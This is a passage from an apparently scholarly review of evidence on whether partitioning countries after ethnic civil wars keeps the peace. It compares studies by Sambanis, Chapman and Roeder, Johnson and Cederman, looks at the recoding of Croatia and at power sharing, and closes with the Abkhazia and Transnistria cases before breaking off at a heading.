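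They also looked beyond civil wars, at new states created between 1955 and 2002. Among those that were at peace when they were created, 5 of the 25 formed by partition (20%) later had an ethnic war or genocide, compared with 15 of the 67 (22%) formed in other ways, mostly by decolonisation. This is useful evidence against the claim that partition is especially likely to cause new wars inside the states it creates. But the comparison includes peaceful break-ups, and it provides little evidence about places where the groups have just been killing each other.

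Johnson tested an idea closer to Kaufmann's original theory that separating ethnic groups keeps the peace. He built an index of how fully a partition separated the groups and applied it to every civil war that ended in partition from 1945 to 2004. Where separation was complete, neither war nor low-level violence returned for at least five years. These partitions kept the peace better than incomplete ones or other outcomes of ethnic wars. The index improved on earlier work because a variable that records only whether a partition happened treats Northern Cyprus, where almost no minority remained, the same as a province where a large minority stayed.

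In their 2009 paper, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that Johnson compared partitions only with one another and assumed that they differ from wars without partition. Johnson, however, claims in the summary to have compared partitions with those wars too. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also ran their models counting only partitions with a very high degree of physical separation, and their main conclusion did not change.

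Both results could be correct, because there are so few complete separations. Suppose there were six, each with the same 26% risk of renewed war as the undivided countries in Sambanis's count. All six would then avoid renewed war by luck about 16% of the time. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the absence of low-level violence. If each of the six had a 54% risk of some violence, all six would avoid it only about 1% of the time.

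Even if the result isn't due to chance, separation may not have caused it, because separation can coincide with a decisive victory or the presence of a guarantor's troops, as in Cyprus. Five years is also a short follow-up period, and it leaves out the 1998 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

### How the 2007 result changed in 2009

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl first reproduced Chapman and Roeder's result exactly. They then made three changes, each separately:

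| Version of the model | Partition coefficient | Approximate 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Chance of peace if it would otherwise be 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.43 | 0.7 to 4.2 | Yes | 99% |
| Outcome is return to civil war only | 1.35 | −0.5 to 3.2 | No | 91% |
| Only the 39 nationalist wars | 1.65 | −0.4 to 3.7 | No | 95% |
| Croatia recoded | 1.37 | 0.1 to 2.7 | Barely | 92% |

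Chapman and Roeder counted a peace as failed if any violence resumed between the parties, even well below the level of war. The 2009 paper's first change was to count only returns to civil war. Partition's record stayed the same, with one failure in seven (14%). The failure rate for the other wars fell to 15 of 65 (23%), because countries with some killing but no new war now counted as successes. Much of partition's apparent advantage had come from counting lower-level violence as failure.

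Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl argue that this undermines the theory as well as the result. Chapman and Roeder say that partition works by making it harder for a quarrel to escalate, so it should prevent wars as well as raids and riots. This is a good objection to the mechanism, but it matters less to people living near the border, who would be better off with fewer killings whatever the reason.

The second change limits the sample to wars that fit Chapman and Roeder's theory, which is about groups that each claim a state of their own. Their list of 72 wars included the Communist rebellion in Burma, the war in Algeria that began in 1992 and other conflicts in which nobody was trying to found a new state. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl judged that only 39 of the 72 fit the theory. With those 39, the coefficient fell to 1.65 and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample explains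 part of the loss of significance, because dropping almost half the wars makes any estimate less certain, whether or not partition works.

The third change, the recoding of Croatia, nearly halved the coefficient by reclassifying one country.

All three revised intervals include the original figure of 2.43, and two also include zero, so it is hard to tell from these data whether partition has a strong effect or none. The replication shows that Chapman and Roeder were too confident, but it doesn't show that partition has no effect.

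### A new list of wars

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also compiled their own list of 145 civil wars. Their strict list of partitions has 12 cases that most scholars would accept. Their lenient list adds 10 in which either the partition or the war is ambiguous.

These lists overlap surprisingly little with the one from 2007, so the two teams were largely studying different events, though both called them partitions. Only two of Chapman and Roeder's seven cases, Bangladesh and Eritrea, appear on the strict list in the same form. Croatia is also on the strict list, but for a different war. Pakistan, Bosnia and Namibia are only on the lenient list, and the Palestine war of the 1940s, the one failure on the 2007 list, is on neither. Most of the cases on the strict list are places such as Abkhazia and Transdniestria that never won general recognition.

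Even Sambanis's coding of Kashmir changed over time. In 2000 he listed a war there as having ended in partition in 1994 and not resumed within two years. The 2009 list records the Kashmir war that began in 1989 as ongoing.

The 2009 definition of a return to war includes new conflicts between different groups, on the grounds that violence soon after a civil war is probably connected to how the war ended. The same rule applies to undivided countries.

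Among the 127 wars with complete data, the estimated effect of partition on peace was negative using the strict list and positive using the lenient one, but neither estimate was close to statistically significant. The strict-list estimate is compatible with anything from partition cutting the odds of peace to a twentieth to partition multiplying them by four. Checks at five years and an analysis of how many months each peace lasted, up to the end of 1999, also showed no benefit.

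The estimates for residual violence were positive on both lists, but none was statistically significant at the usual level. The largest was for ethnic wars on the lenient list, and the authors call it unstable. Since the studies of 2000, 2007 and 2008 all have results in the same direction, a reduction in low-level violence is the most plausible benefit of partition in this literature, though it is much less certain than the 2007 figures suggest.

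Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl found that a country's economy predicted peace better than partition did. Higher income and faster growth after the war made peace more likely, while dependence on raw material exports made it less likely.

They also found that peace was less likely in countries divided among many ethnic groups. Partition does not always produce less diverse states, so this finding seems to favour it only in some cases, and researchers have to check each one. On an index that runs from 0, where everyone belongs to one group, towards 1, where almost any two people belong to different groups, Ethiopia scores 0.76 and Eritrea 0.65. Bangladesh, at 0.22, is much less diverse than Pakistan, at 0.53.

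The paper criticizes other studies but is modest about its own results, which it calls "suggestive evidence." It does not claim to have identified the precise effect of partition. Its conclusion that partition does not work in general is still stronger than its confidence intervals justify. It would be safer to say that nobody has shown partition to work in general.

### Croatia's two wars

Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991 and fought the Yugoslav army and its local Serb allies. In January 1992 it signed a ceasefire with the Yugoslav army, and the European Community recognised the new state. But Serb forces held the Krajina region and wanted to separate it from Croatia. They fought the Croatian army, mostly at a low level, until Croatia retook the region in a large offensive in August 1995.

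A researcher has to decide whether this was one war or two, and which ended in partition. The published answers differ:

| Study | After the war of 1991 | After the war that ended in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Sambanis, 2000 | Partition, which failed | Partition, which held |
| Chapman and Roeder, 2007 | De facto separation, which failed | Partition, which held |
| Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, 2009 | Partition, which failed | No partition; peace held |

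Chapman and Roeder in effect counted Croatia's second war as evidence against de facto separation and the peace after 1995 as evidence for partition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that Croatia had already left Yugoslavia when the second war began, and that there was no partition in 1995, when the rebel Serbs failed to secede.

Their correction adds a partition that failed and removes one that held. The total is still seven, but the number of failures rises from one to two, and the failure rate from 14% to 29%. If the second war counts as a return to war, the rate for the other 65 cases falls from 23% to 22%, because Croatia's failure is no longer counted among them. In this crude comparison, moving one country is enough to make partition riskier than the other outcomes instead of safer.

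The correction is persuasive, although the objection about 1995 applies equally to Sambanis's own list from 2000. Chapman and Roeder's own test of recognition also supports the correction, because Britain and France, two permanent members of the Security Council, belonged to the European Community when it recognised Croatia in January 1992.

Johnson, by contrast, did not count a partition in 1992 "because of the difficulty of categorizing it as a war end", as quoted in the 2009 paper. He argued that the war had not ended because fighting continued, citing the siege of Dubrovnik, battles between the Croatian army and the Krajina Serbs in January and September 1993, and another Croatian offensive in May 1995.

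Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reply that the war over Croatia's secession from Yugoslavia did end, because Croatia won it. They consider the fighting that followed a different war, in which Serbs tried to leave Croatia and the rebels faced a new government. They add that the siege of Dubrovnik killed few civilians after 1991 (about 20, by a UN estimate), and that any war between the Yugoslav and Croatian armies after Croatia's recognition would have been international.

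Johnson's coding is based on when the fighting ended, while the 2009 rule is based on when sovereignty changed. Under either rule, the new border did not stop Serbs and Croats from killing each other. Johnson's rule has a serious drawback, because it leaves out partitions that fail so quickly that the war never ends and there is no outcome to score. The 2009 rule has the opposite drawback, because it can count a conflict that had already started as a failure of the partition.

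The dates also weaken the case for counting Croatia as a return to war within two years. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl end the first war in December 1991 but say that the fighting in Krajina reached the level of civil war only in 1995, so strictly the first two years contain low-level violence and no new civil war. This doesn't affect the coefficient of 1.37, since Chapman and Roeder's outcome includes low-level violence.

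### Resampling and matching

With only seven partitions, the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty may be wrong. Researchers can check them by bootstrapping. They draw a new random sample of the same size from the original cases, allowing the same war to appear more than once, and estimate the effect again. Repeating this many times shows how much the estimate depends on which cases happened to be in the data.

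Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl repeatedly sampled the 39 nationalist wars with replacement, and the interval for partition's estimated effect ran from −3.16 to 7.74. It was so wide because Palestine was the only failure. More than a third of such samples leave Palestine out, so partition appears to work every time, while others include it twice or more. They also drew 1,000 samples for the models of all civil wars from their own list, and the uncertainty was again extremely large.

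Researchers use matching to address the selection effect. An ordinary regression adjusts for differences between partitioned and undivided countries by assuming that factors such as income have a regular effect across their whole range. Matching relaxes that assumption by comparing each war that led to partition only with the most similar wars that did not.

On the strict list, the 2009 paper found that peace was 33 percentage points less common after partition than in the matched wars. With twelve partitions, that is a difference of about four cases. A gap that large would arise by chance 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. For ethnic wars and the lenient list, peace was 17 points less common after partition, a gap that could easily be chance. In Chapman and Roeder's data, the same method showed that peace was 29 points more common after partition, a difference of two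 cases in seven that could also easily be chance.

The matching results therefore lean against partition on both of the 2009 lists, whereas the regression results slightly favoured it on the lenient one. But the matches were poor. Some partitions on the strict list had no counterpart that was reasonably close on every measured factor, and the software found no matches in the 2007 data until its normal limits were removed. There may be no undivided country similar enough to Pakistan in 1971 to show what would have happened if Bangladesh had not separated.

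Matching does not account for unmeasured differences between wars that ended in partition and wars that did not. In 2000 Sambanis tried to address this problem with instrumental variables, which must make partition more likely but have no other connection with whether peace lasts. The 2009 paper concedes that his variables probably fail that test and expresses doubt that a suitable one exists.

### Which wars end in partition

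Partition usually follows a war that the rebels have won or at least not lost. Sambanis found it more likely after a rebel victory or an informal truce than after other endings. A government that crushes a rebellion has no reason to divide the country, so wars that ended this way are a poor comparison for partitions. The fairest comparison would be with wars in which rebels held territory at the end but the country stayed together. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl came closer to this comparison by leaving out government victories, and their result did not change.

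Ethnic and religious wars ended in partition more often than ideological ones, and wars in countries with a few large ethnic groups did so more often than wars in countries with many small ones. Sambanis suggests that large groups find it easier to organise a rebellion and defend territory. Partition was not more common in the most diverse countries, which suggests that it does not happen mainly because diverse societies cannot live together after a war. The 2009 paper leaves open whether few groups in those countries want to secede or whether foreign governments refuse to recognise them.

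According to Chapman and Roeder, recognised partitions followed only the deadliest wars and happened only under very repressive governments. On a scale from −10 for the harshest autocracy to +10 for full democracy, no country that scored above −4 before its war had a recognised partition. Wars that ended in recognised partition had lasted seven years on average, compared with just over three for those that ended in de facto separation. Any difference in how the two kinds of partition turn out could therefore be due mostly to the earlier wars rather than to recognition.

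Foreign troops also complicate the comparison. Peace operations were present after 71% of the recognised partitions and 70% of the de facto separations, but after only a third of the wars that ended in autonomy or a unitary state. Where peacekeepers were present, peace lasted in 80% of recognised partitions, 71% of de facto separations and 64% of countries kept whole. The 80% figure represents four cases out of five, and Chapman and Roeder warn against relying on it.

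Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl report that partitioned countries were richer than unpartitioned ones before the war but had much lower growth after it. Researchers usually adjust for growth because it helps to predict peace. But if partition damaged the economy, for instance by cutting a region off from its markets, adjusting for growth hides part of the harm.

### What seven to twenty-two cases cannot show

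With only seven partitions in the sample, a single case changes the rate of renewed war by 14 percentage points. Among the 65 other civil wars in the 2007 data, 23% resumed within two years. If partition had no effect and the same rate applied to the seven partitions, there would still be about a 50% chance of a record as good as the actual one, with at most one war resuming.

Small samples can also hide a real benefit. Sambanis saw five failures among his 21 partitions. If partition had halved the risk of renewed war from 26% to 13%, he would still have had about a one in eight chance of seeing five or more. His data make so large a benefit unlikely but do not rule it out.

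Both calculations treat the cases as independent, and many of them aren't. Seven of the twelve partitions on the strict list came out of the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia in a single decade. They share a region, a recent history and to some extent the same outside powers, so they provide less evidence than seven unrelated partitions would. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl allowed for this when calculating their uncertainty, but that adjustment does not make up for the small number of independent cases.

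The short follow-up period also limits the analysis. Most of the partitions on the strict list date from the 1990s, and the data stop at the end of that decade, so the analysis follows those countries for less than ten years and cannot show whether their borders would hold for a generation.

The small number of cases is most limiting when asking what kind of partition is likely to last, which is the question a government would want answered. The theories suggest that it depends on whether the border is recognised, whether the groups are fully separated and whether a guarantor is present. These conditions can combine in eight ways, so even the lenient list has an average of fewer than three cases per combination. Chapman and Roeder could study recognition and Johnson could study separation, but the list is too short to reliably estimate how the conditions work together.

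## Long-run data on redrawn borders, divided groups and power sharing

Lists of civil wars contain too few partitions to show which kinds are likely to last. A team based mainly at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, has therefore studied ethnic groups and borders instead of wars. They track each group year by year, over two centuries in Europe, to see whether it is more likely to rebel when a border divides it or leaves it under another group's rule. This gives them far more observations, but most concern borders that don't match where ethnic groups live, and only a few show what happened after a border was redrawn.

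### Measuring the fit from old maps

Cederman, Girardin and colleagues (2025), in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, started with 350 scans of historical maps and kept 73 that showed ethnic groups in enough detail. Geographers had drawn most of them from census data, usually on language. Some mapmakers had political motives. The team excluded a 1918 map by the Lithuanian National Committee, for example, because it showed a much larger Lithuanian area than 24 other maps did.

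To combine the remaining maps, they first put the group names on a common level, so that "Bavarians" on one map became "Germans". They then laid a grid over Europe and calculated the share of maps from each period that placed a group in each cell. A group counts as living in a cell if at least half of the maps show it there, so at least six of twelve maps for the Hungarians. Under this rule, one nationalist mapmaker can't move a boundary far, but a bias that most mapmakers shared would remain.

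Laying state borders over the result divides each group into segments. Belgium, for example, contains a Dutch, a French and a German segment, each part of a group that extends beyond the country. For the historical European data, the team usually treats the largest segment around the capital as the one in power. This rule gives every segment a status in every year, but it is crude. Vilnius falls about 500 metres outside the Lithuanian area, so the team corrected that case by hand.

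They measure the overall fit with mutual information, a quantity from information theory. If knowing the local ethnic group makes it much easier to guess which state a random point in Europe is in, the two sets of borders fit well. Mutual information is H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) is the uncertainty about one map and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once the other map is known. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

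On that scale, the fit in Europe rose from 0.74 in 1886 to 0.86 in 2019. The chance that two people from the same state belonged to the same group rose from about 0.55 to 0.80. Border changes account for 56% of the improvement in fit, mostly after the First World War and the fall of the Soviet Union. The other 44% came from changes in where groups lived, most of them violent.

That 44% complicates any comparison between well-fitting and badly fitting states. A minority that a government has killed or expelled no longer appears in the data and cannot rebel, so some of today's well-fitting states look peaceful partly because their violence happened earlier.

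### How much a poor fit raises the risk

A group has home rule if it controls the government of the state it lives in. A border can violate the nationalist ideal by denying a group home rule, by dividing the group, or both. The combinations had different records in Europe after 1816, compared with a group that is united in its own state:

| Situation of the group | Example | Record in Europe |
|---|---|---|
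| United, under foreign rule | Hungarians under Austria in 1848 | More rebellion |
| Divided, ruling each part | Germans before reunification | No clear change in rebellion; fewer military disputes between the states |
| Divided, ruling one part but not another | Bulgarians in Serbia in 1885 | Much more rebellion; more territorial claims and military disputes between states |
| Divided, under foreign rule everywhere | Poles in the nineteenth century | Much more rebellion |

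In the last two situations, the extra risk of rebellion was roughly five times the average risk for all segments. If, hypothetically, the average segment had a 0.2% chance of starting a civil war in any year, a segment cut off from a state that its own people rule would have an extra risk of about 1 percentage point a year. Over a decade, that would add nearly 10 points, though most such groups would still stay at peace.

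The political scientist Myron Weiner described the third situation in 1971 and called it the Macedonian syndrome. A minority wants to leave, a neighbouring state wants to take it in, and the minority's own government suspects both. In Europe, a neighbouring state was even more likely to make territorial claims and start military disputes if its kin had already fought their own government. Such minorities also faced a higher risk of ethnic cleansing.

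The pattern is weaker in the worldwide data from 1946 onward. Foreign rule still made civil war more likely, and division added to the risk, but by less than in Europe. States with kin under foreign rule made more territorial claims and gave more support to rebels, yet they were no more likely to start military disputes. Cederman and colleagues suggest that governments armed rebels instead of invading because of the postwar norm against taking territory. The result also fits other explanations, such as the superpowers restraining their allies during the Cold War.

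These results don't fully support either side of the argument over partition. A partition that gives an oppressed group its own state moves most of its people from foreign rule to home rule, which should lower the risk of rebellion. But anyone left behind becomes a minority with a kin state next door, as do members of the old majority who end up inside the new state, such as the Serbs of Krajina when Croatia became independent. In both Europe and the wider world, groups in that position had a higher risk of rebellion than undivided groups under foreign rule. An incomplete partition can therefore replace one large discontented group with two smaller ones that are more likely to rebel. The estimates are for each group, so they can't show whether the exchange is worth it, since two small rebellions may kill fewer people than one large one.

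### Groups that a border has split

In *Redemption through Rebellion*, a draft of an article published in 2022, Cederman, Rüegger and Schvitz (2019) measure how far state borders divide ethnic groups. They treat all Kurds, for instance, as one group, whether they live in Turkey, Syria, Iraq, Iran or Armenia.

Their index has the same form as the usual measure of a country's ethnic diversity, turned around. It amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group live in different states:

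F = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the share of the group in the first state, s₂ the share in the second, and so on. A group that lives entirely in one state scores 0. If a new border cuts off a fifth of it, the score rises to 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. An even split between two states gives 0.5. The score is the same whether the group governs both halves or neither, so the researchers have to account for political power separately.

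The border data start in 1886, so the analysis can distinguish between a group being divided now and having once been less divided. Both conditions made civil war more likely, even after accounting for the group's exclusion from government and any recent loss of power. Much of the effect of division came through irredentist claims, which are demands to unite a group's scattered territory in one state.

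Researchers give several reasons why losing an earlier unity should make a group more likely to rebel. People compare their situation with the past they remember or have read about, and a lost union makes the present border seem unjust. It also gives activists a specific goal to rally people around. Kin across the border may send money, weapons or fighters, as Russia did in eastern Ukraine. The collapse of an empire can be especially dangerous because members of the former ruling group suddenly become a minority, as happened to Russians after 1991 and to Hungarians after the First World War.

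Part of the link could still run the other way, since a rebellious group is more likely to end up with a border through it. Colonial Africa allows a partial check, because European governments drew many borders there with little regard for who lived nearby, so the groups they divided were probably not already more rebellious than the rest. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou found in 2016 that African groups with a unified government before colonisation were more likely to experience conflict if a colonial border had later divided them. This is some of the best evidence that a new border can cause later violence, although a border drawn in ignorance of the local population is likely to do more harm than one meant to separate two warring groups.

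Grievances about a border can also last much longer than the people who lived through the change. *The Future Is History* (Cederman, Pengl and colleagues, 2024) used European state borders going back to 1100 to find groups that could plausibly claim a lost "golden age". A group counted as having lost unity if an earlier state had contained a significantly larger share of its present homeland than its current state does, and as having lost independence if plausible ancestors had ruled such a state. The history did not have to be accurate. Franjo Tudjman, who led Croatia to independence in 1991, called it the fulfilment of a centuries-old dream, though historians dispute whether medieval Croats had a distinct identity.

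Groups with a plausible golden age were more likely to rebel. Territorial claims and military disputes were also more likely where a state's leading group had kin who were cut off from an earlier, more unified state and now lived under foreign rule. The effect held only for governments that openly promoted nationalist views. That supports the idea that stories of a golden age matter, and makes it less likely that old borders simply mark places that were always violent. However, Cederman and colleagues measured only whether past borders would have supported such a story, not the stories themselves.

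A group may therefore come to remember a partition as the end of its golden age. Chapman and Roeder expect a rump state to lose interest in territory it no longer governs, but in these data some groups were still more likely to fight over a loss long after it happened. Both can be true if most claims fade and a few are later revived, but a government drawing a border cannot reliably predict which claims will be revived.

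### Old lines and peaceful separations

Where a border runs may matter as well as whom it divides. David Carter and Hein Goemans, in *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011), examined new international borders of the twentieth century and found that most followed earlier administrative lines. Those that did had fewer territorial disputes afterwards, and those disputes were much less likely to become military. Carter and Goemans argue that an old line gives both governments an obvious border to agree on. A commission that draws a new line has to justify every part of it, and each side can reasonably hope to win a better one.

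They also found that new borders did not generally follow ethnic or defensive principles. But Cederman and colleagues find that ethnic boundaries made a state border more likely in Europe and Asia, though not in Africa or the Americas. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an administrative line can also be an ethnic one, as with many borders between the Soviet republics, which roughly separated the groups the republics were named after.

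When the old boundary doesn't match the ethnic map, a partition that follows the boundary avoids haggling over the line but leaves minorities on the wrong side, as happened in Croatia. Drawing the line by ethnicity instead leaves fewer people stranded but creates an untested border. Kaufmann's theory favours drawing it by ethnicity, while Carter and Goemans's evidence favours keeping the old boundary, at least for keeping peace between the two governments. They measure only conflict between states, so their results don't count a minority's rebellion against its new rulers.

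The political scientist Jaroslav Tir studied countries that broke up in the twentieth century and found, in work published in 2005, that rump and successor states had more peaceful relations when the separation had been peaceful. Part of this is probably a selection effect, since governments that can negotiate a separation are less hostile to begin with and would have been less likely to fight under almost any arrangement. But the method of separation could also matter directly, because a war leaves deaths to avenge and often an army on land that both sides claim. The finding gives limited support to partition as a way to stop a war, since by then a peaceful separation is no longer possible.

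### From a bad fit to a better border

The maps don't establish that governments should redraw borders to fit ethnic groups. A doctor may know that people with a certain blood count live longer without knowing whether a drug that changes the count will help, because the drug has effects of its own. Similarly, even if groups that have always had their own state are peaceful, a group that has just received one has angry neighbours, a new minority and perhaps a million refugees.

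The maps show that rebellion was more common among groups under foreign rule, in many countries and over a long period. The European results don't rely on projecting modern states back into the past, an error that Cederman and colleagues find in earlier work. They also hold when the team uses only maps from before 1886, which later border disputes can't have influenced. It remains uncertain how much of the extra violence the border caused, because poor, weakly governed regions may be prone both to foreign rule and to revolt. Language is also only a rough guide to national loyalty. The team classes Russian speakers in Ukraine as ethnic Russians but acknowledges that many of them identify with Ukraine.

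*Partition, Power Sharing and Peace*, a 2024 study summarised in Cederman and colleagues' book, examines what happened when borders moved around the world between 1946 and 2017. It looks at pairs of ethnic groups and treats partition as a fall in how much the two live in the same state. The break-up of Yugoslavia, for example, put most Serbs and most Croats in different states, but Croatia and Bosnia still contained both groups. Like Johnson's index, the measure therefore captures incomplete partitions.

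The method is called difference-in-differences. If the share of pairs in conflict falls from 30% to 20% after a new border separates them, but also falls from 30% to 22% over the same years among pairs that no border separated, only 2 of the 10 percentage points can be attributed to partition. Differences between pairs that stay constant over time, such as a mountain range or an old hatred, cancel out.

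The study found only mixed evidence that partition by itself reduces conflict between groups, and incomplete partition was more likely to increase it. Partitions were more peaceful when they left little domination of one group by another. Cederman and his co-authors conclude that when partition works, it does so by freeing people from foreign rule rather than by moving them apart. If they are right, a mixed successor state that treats its minority as an equal should be safe, which Kaufmann would deny.

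This is a better test than comparing countries at one moment, but it assumes that the separated pairs would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. Partitions tend to happen when an empire collapses or an army wins, which is also when trends change. The level of domination afterwards also depends partly on how much the groups already hated each other.

Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon (2025), writing for a general audience in *Understanding Contemporary Conflict*, say that partition can sometimes reduce domination but "more often triggers fresh grievances and instability". This is a stronger claim than "mixed evidence". It fits the result for incomplete partitions, and since most partitions are incomplete, it may fairly describe what happens in practice, but it isn't a finding about partition in general.

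### Whether power sharing does as well

If foreign rule is the problem, power sharing in the capital or autonomy for a region might solve it without a new border. Cederman claims in the journal *Nations and Nationalism* that power sharing can pacify "at least as well as ethno-nationalist border change".

The main support comes from *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022), by Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig. Gent, a political scientist who reviewed the book, judged that it provides a good deal of evidence that both kinds of power sharing make civil war less likely. The book argues that sharing power reduces grievances and builds confidence between groups. It measures how power is shared in practice rather than what constitutions promise, and it covers countries both before and after wars.

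Selection effects make power sharing look worse than it is. Governments seldom give ministries to a group that poses no threat, so most deals come where violence is already likely, and a simple comparison therefore links power sharing with violence. Wucherpfennig (2011) tried to correct for this by modelling a government's decision to accommodate a group and the return of conflict as parts of one process. After the correction, power sharing helped prevent renewed violence. The result depends on how well the model describes the government's decision, which is hard to check.

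Worldwide trends also somewhat support Cederman's argument. About 66% of ethnic groups were excluded from national power at the end of the Second World War and about 57% around 2010, and ethnic civil wars became less common from the mid-1990s. Since 2010, exclusion has risen and the decline in ethnic civil war has levelled off. But the Cold War ended and peacekeeping expanded in the same period, so the trends alone are weak evidence.

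Critics of power sharing argue that it breaks down. Chapman and Roeder estimated slightly worse results for autonomy than for a unitary state, though the difference was not significant. Lebanon divided its highest offices among religious communities in 1943 and fell into civil war in 1975. Rwanda's government agreed in 1993 to share ministries and the army with Tutsi-led rebels, but extremists began the genocide the next year, before the new government had taken office. Sudan created its Southern Region in 1972, abolished it in 1983, and fought another war there for two decades. In Ethiopia, the Tigrayans' party gradually lost its place in the national government after 2018, and war followed in 2020.

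The measured failure rate of power sharing depends heavily on how researchers count these failures. Suppose ten countries adopt power sharing, the arrangement collapses in four, and three of those four then go to war. A researcher who counts only power sharing in practice may record no wars under it, because each war began after the group had lost its share of power. A researcher who counts from the date of the deal records a failure rate of 30%. Researchers count partitions the second way, so any war between the two sides after the border is created counts as a failure of partition.

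Defenders of power sharing can fairly reply that a deal nobody carried out, like Rwanda's, doesn't test power sharing. Kaufmann defends partition similarly, saying that the notorious cases were incomplete. Both replies may be right about what each remedy would do if fully applied. But a government choosing between partition and power sharing needs to know how often each will be fully applied, and on that question the evidence for power sharing is weaker than Cederman's claim suggests.

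His own results show why a breakdown is so dangerous. Groups that have lost independence are more likely to rebel, and other studies he cites find the same for groups that have lost autonomy or a place in government. A region that loses a parliament it has had for ten years is left with leaders and a grievance that it lacked before. The commitment problem applies here too, because the majority can usually take back the powers it gave. Independence is harder to reverse, particularly once the new state has an army and recognition.

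Power sharing also can't unite a group that a border has divided. Cederman and colleagues think open borders can ease that problem, and point to the European Union's role in making power sharing workable in Northern Ireland. They accept that some nationalists will refuse to share a government on any terms. They expect that refusing a two-state solution will prolong the violence between Israelis and Palestinians, so even they favour partition in at least one case.

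The claim that power sharing works at least as well as partition is therefore plausible but unproven. There is good evidence that groups with a real share of power rebel less often, and no comparable evidence that partition generally brings peace. But nobody has yet compared the results of the two from the date each was adopted, among conflicts that were equally severe at the start. Until somebody does, the better argument for trying power sharing first is that it is easier to undo. Southern Sudanese could still choose independence after autonomy had failed, though only after a second war, whereas people expelled during a partition seldom get to go home.

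## Neighbourhood data and computer simulations

In theory, the security dilemma operates between villages and between streets, a scale too local for national statistics to show. Researchers have looked for it there by tracing who fled where during a war, comparing neighbouring districts, and simulating violence on census maps.

### Separation during the war in Abkhazia

Abkhazia, in the north-west of Georgia, had about 525,000 people before its war, of whom 46% were Georgian and 18% Abkhaz. Many towns and villages were mixed. Georgian forces entered in August 1992. In 2008 Johnson interviewed 24 soldiers and officials, and about 150 civilians from both sides. He asked the civilians when they and their neighbours had left. He checked the accounts against news reports and the files of a joint commission that exchanged stranded civilians.

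Much of what he found fits Kaufmann's theory. People fled to areas their own side held, and commanders treated the other group's villages as a military threat. Abkhaz forces seized Kochara, a Georgian village behind their lines, because Georgian troops could have used it to cut a supply route. The groups were largely separated by the end of 1992 and almost completely separated by the end of spring 1993.

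But the war went on, and in September 1993 Abkhaz forces attacked Sukhumi, the regional capital, and took nearly all of Abkhazia within about two weeks. More than 150,000 Georgians fled. According to Johnson, this last phase caused more death and displacement than all the earlier ones combined. The Abkhaz forces were trying to take back land. Few Abkhaz were left in Sukhumi to rescue, and the Abkhaz security minister told Johnson that his side had not taken them into consideration.

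Johnson attributes the outcome to the balance of power. Under a ceasefire signed in July 1993 and guaranteed by Russia, Georgia withdrew most of its heavy weapons from the area around Sukhumi. The Abkhaz then attacked, just as civil war resumed among Georgians. Russia protested but did not intervene. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, since Georgia disarmed under the agreement and then lost almost everything.

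A supporter of Kaufmann could reply that the two regions were not really defensible, because one Abkhaz area was cut off from the rest and no river or mountain range marked the front there. Johnson answers that Georgian forces shelled this enclave but never tried to storm it. I think the bigger difficulty for Kaufmann is that Abkhaz leaders claimed all of Abkhazia, so they still saw the Georgians in Sukhumi as being on the wrong side of the border. This fits Sambanis's objection that many wars are about gain as well as fear.

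Lists of Georgian civilian deaths support the same conclusion. Deaths rose sharply where territory changed hands and much less where one side kept control, even though Georgians fled from the latter areas too. Johnson suggests that preventing offensives may save more lives than moving people. However, he had no comparable list for Abkhaz civilians, and one war can show only that separation sometimes fails to stop the fighting.

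### Why Transnistria stayed quiet

Johnson's cross-national index linked complete separation to lasting peace after a war, but peace also held after some partitions that left large minorities. To find out why, he compared Abkhazia with Transnistria, a strip of land that broke away from Moldova in a war that killed about 1,000 people. When that war ended in 1992, about 40% of Transnistria's people were ethnic Romanians and about 30% of people in the rest of Moldova were Slavs, yet violence did not resume in the next five years.

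By 1998, at least 30,000 Georgians had returned to Gali, a district of Abkhazia on the new border. That May, Georgian guerrillas seized the lower part of the district with help from Georgian Interior Ministry troops. Abkhaz forces drove them out within six days. The fighting probably killed hundreds of people, and about 40,000 Georgian civilians fled.

*Keeping the peace after partition* (Johnson, 2015) argues that strong state institutions matter more for a lasting peace than separating the groups. Transnistria's leaders had taken control of most of their territory before the war, and the fighting was mostly in two towns, so their police and security services survived it. When Moldova sent men in to destabilise the region, the Transnistrian authorities caught them. Abkhazia's war left it in ruins. It had about 150 police officers in Gali, or 3.5 per 1,000 residents, whereas international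 estimates suggest that a divided society needs about 24 soldiers and police per 1,000 after a war.

The behaviour of the Gali Georgians also counts against the idea that people cannot cooperate with an enemy group after an ethnic war. Guerrillas told Johnson that they avoided local Georgians because some informed the Abkhaz authorities. Residents dug trenches for the guerrillas and raised Georgian flags only after the guerrillas had taken control. This suggests that a minority's behaviour depends heavily on who controls its village. It is hardly evidence of reconciliation, since Abkhaz forces burned houses in reprisal for attacks.

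The two wars differed in other ways that could explain the result. The Abkhaz war killed about eight times as many people. The Russian army had also intervened to stop the fighting in Moldova, and Moldova would probably have faced it again in a new war. In Gali, by contrast, the Russian-led peacekeepers did nothing in 1998. Transnistria may have had both a more reliable guarantor and a better police force.

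Johnson's comparison within Gali avoids most of these problems. Upper Gali had the same Georgian minority and Abkhaz government as lower Gali but a much stronger police presence, and the guerrillas left it alone. The police may not fully explain the difference, however, because a reservoir separates upper Gali from Georgia, while guerrillas could easily cross the shallow river into lower Gali. By keeping raiders out, the reservoir also gave the Abkhaz time to build up their administration.

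### How the patch-size model works

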